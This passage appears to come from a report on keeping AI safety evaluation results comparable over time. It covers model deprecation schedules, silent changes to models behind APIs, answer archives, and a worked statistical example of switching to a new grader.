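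OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary of 2.3. The score averages six areas, so if one of five reviewers in a single area lowered OpenAI by a full letter, the score would fall by 0.03. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large for one such change to explain, although part of it may reflect missing information, since xAI did not return the survey this time.

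Nobody can take the two new indicators out of the published scores, because reviewers give one grade for each area and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute could have measured the effect by asking reviewers to grade that area twice, with and without the new evidence.

Changes like these can easily be reported as part of a trend. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company scored 41, 17 points lower than the year before. That edition was the first to change the indicators, and it added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year", probably based on this index. Comparing the same companies on the unchanged indicators would show how much of the decline was real.

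### How old models become unavailable

Testers can rerun old models only for a limited time, because developers usually withdraw them within a year or two. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. It gave 27 weeks' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but is giving 60 days for Opus 4.5.

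Several models that testers have relied on are about to disappear:

| Model | Shutdown date | Use in safety or capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | OpenAI's comparison of deceptive replies; METR's time horizons |
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 | METR's comparison of two harnesses |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | grader in a study of inconsistent verdicts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 | METR's time horizons |

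Opus 4.5 is one of the few models suited to linking METR's older tasks to the harder ones of November 2026. METR has until 22 January to run the model on the new tasks, unless it has already done so or gets special access.

Model retirement also affects research outside safety testing. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 5,242 medical papers that used the 50 most common models. In 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement.

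A model's interface can change while the model is still running. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. Testers who want to repeat an old run at a temperature of 0 therefore need an earlier version of the interface and a model that still accepts the setting. OpenAI scheduled its service for running tests, including the graders that customers had set up there, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

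### Preserved weights and who can use them

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, run any of these models on a future test, but the promise doesn't require it to do so or to let anyone else run them.

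Outside evaluators can use one retired model, Claude Opus 3. Paying customers can still chat with it on claude.ai, and researchers can apply for API access. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to approve these requests liberally, but it makes no similar promise for other models. Anthropic also offers safety researchers free use of its models, but that programme excludes nonpublic ones. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, which could help a well-funded evaluator.

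Saving a model's weights may not be enough to reproduce an old result. A hosted service also includes system prompts, filters and serving software, and any of them can change a failure rate. To remeasure a retired model, a developer therefore has to preserve those parts too, or test the old and new models without them.

### Models that change under the same name

A model can also change without announcement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the connections through which companies offer a model. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the service gave for the most likely next words or word fragments. A lasting shift in these probabilities means the model or the system running it has changed.

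In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by other companies and none at OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't show what changed or whether a safety score would have moved.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) is less reassuring about OpenAI. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of the codes that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system's configuration. Over two months, none of the six model names they followed had a stable enough code, even when the name included a fixed date. Both findings can be true because a provider can alter its servers without noticeably changing the answers, and Chauvin's team ignored small shifts. But an outsider can't tell from the code alone whether a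 change matters.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If the failure rate on degraded requests had been 10 points higher, a safety test run when 16% of requests were degraded would have shown an overall increase of 1.6 points.

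Their newer method works even when a service doesn't provide the model's output probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so even a tiny change to the model alters how often each word appears. Evaluators could run this check on both the tested model and the grader before every round of tests.

### Reference models and response archives

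Testers who can't keep a company's old models can use open-weight models instead. These stay available and unchanged if the tester stores the files and runs them on the same software each time. Hosted copies are less reliable. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that in one audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, 11 had drifted from the original.

Running the same stored models on every version of a test shows when a change makes the test easier or harder for them. The same change can affect other models differently, as METR found when it changed its harness. So the stored models are good for detecting a break in comparability, but a poor basis for correcting the scores of a much stronger model.

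An archive stores the answers of the models that matter most, including those that no longer run. Its weakness is that it can't contain answers to questions that nobody had asked:

| | Retired model, kept by its developer | Open-weight model, stored by the tester | Archive of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a new grader | yes | yes | yes |
| Ask new questions | yes | yes | no |
| Run new agent tasks | yes | yes | no |
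| Measure a company's earlier models | yes | only if they were open-weight | yes, on the old questions |
| Who can use it | the developer, or others with permission | anyone with enough computing power | anyone who has the files |

Agent tasks are the hardest to archive because each step depends on the one before. If a tester changes a tool or a file, the rest of the stored run no longer shows what the model would have done. A changed question in a chat test needs only one new answer.

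*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of an archive. Sarkar tested how consistently eight models described the structure of a prompt, and the provider withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Because he had saved most of the raw outputs, he could still recheck his analysis, and he found that another reasonable way of merging repeated measurements moved the main result by 7 percentage points. But he could not find out why a ninth model had never returned an answer. He suspected the time limit in his own software but could not test this because the model was no longer available.

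Sarkar only began saving the outputs partway through the study. Inspect logs each run by default, which makes this mistake less likely. The archive also needs the system prompt, any tool calls, the settings and the exact names and dates of the model and grader, so that a later grader can work under the same conditions as the first. It should include runs that crashed, so that a later analyst can check how many the tester left out.

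### A grader upgrade, step by step

Suppose a developer has tested four generations of models, A to D, on the same 1,200 harmful requests and stored every answer. It now wants to replace its grader. It first freezes the old one by saving its instructions, settings and exact model version. If another company hosts the old grader, the developer has to finish comparing the two graders before that company withdraws the old one, which may be within 60 days.

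The developer then runs both graders on the same stored answers. How many answers this takes depends on how often the graders disagree. If D is the share of answers on which they disagree and *d* is the shift in the failure rate that the developer wants to detect, the number needed for each model is about:

n = 7.85 × D / d²

For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,200 answers if there is disagreement on 6% of them, or about 2,000 if there is disagreement on 10%. Detecting that the shift is 2 points larger for one model than for another takes twice as many answers from each model.

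The results might look like this:

| Model | Old grader | New grader | Flagged only by new | Flagged only by old | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 14.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 points |
| B | 11.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% | +1.5 points |
| C | 9.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% | +2.5 points |
| D (newest) | 7.0% | 11.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | +4.0 points |

If the developer had switched graders when it released D, the published rate would have risen from 9% to 11%, although both graders show a decline from C to D. Subtracting the average shift of 2.25 points from D's new score would give 8.75%, making D seem hardly better than C. The shift is 3 points larger for D than for A (95% interval 1.1 to 4.9), so applying the same correction to every model would be wrong.

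To find out which grader is right about D, people label all 678 answers that at least one grader flagged, without knowing which grader flagged them or which model wrote them. For each model, they also label 300 answers that both graders passed. This takes about 1,900 labels in total, while labeling the whole archive would take 4,800.

Suppose people confirm every failure that both graders flagged and find none among the answers that both passed. For A, they also confirm 27 of the 36 answers that only the new grader flagged and 6 of the 24 that only the old one did. For D, they confirm 48 of 60 and 4 of 12. The failure rates are then 14.8% for A and 10.3% for D, a fall of 4.4 points. The new grader's 4-point fall is close to this, while the old grader's 7-point fall overstates the improvement. Even if people find no failures among 300 answers that both graders passed, the true failure rate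 among such answers could be as high as about 1%, which could add almost a point to either model's rate.

The developer publishes both series for all four models and uses the new one from then on. It also has to reconsider any rule that depends on the scores. If it had promised not to release a model that failed more than 10% of these requests, D would pass under the old grader and fail under the new one. Deciding how to convert the limit for the new grader before seeing D's results would make it harder for the developer to choose a limit that suits it.

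The last step is to record the revision. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, an entry contains the test's name, a description of the change and, where one applies, the version number. For a safety trend, the entry should also give the date, the reason for the change, and the shift in each model's score with its uncertainty. Readers need the size of the shift to judge whether any difference between old and new scores matters.

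### Rules, proposals and objections

New laws require some records, but not the ones this procedure needs. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's design, training and data, and to keep auditing riskier models. They report that California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" of their systems. Neither law, as they describe it, requires companies to keep old tests, store answers or measure the effect of a new grader. They argue that these laws are written as if a model's name identifies one fixed system, which is often untrue of hosted services.

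Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact version of every model, and recommend using models with archived open weights for work that others must be able to repeat for years. Sarkar wants rankings to come with the raw outputs, the date of measurement and a check of whether other reasonable analyses change the order. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers use cryptography to prove which configuration produced an answer. This needs the provider's cooperation, unlike a test run from outside.

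Cost is the most common objection. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, and Inspect Evals warns that rerunning agent tests can be expensive. Even small costs can end a series. An independent project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. But old models don't have to be available all year to keep a trend comparable. A developer could load a few of them for several days whenever a test changes, and regrading stored answers requires no old models.

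Secrecy is harder to overcome, because developers may not want outsiders to run models without the usual safeguards, and an archive of successful attacks would contain the instructions that the tests are meant to help keep from users. An outside auditor could work with the archive on the developer's premises and publish only the scores. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but they would not have to rely on the developer alone.

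Rerunning a test can also leak it. MLCommons keeps its official prompts hidden and publishes separate practice prompts, so that developers can't train on the real ones. But anyone who tests a model through a company's own service sends the prompts to that company, and each new run gives it another chance to collect them. A tester can rescore archived answers without showing the prompts to that company again if a different company hosts the grader or the tester runs it locally.
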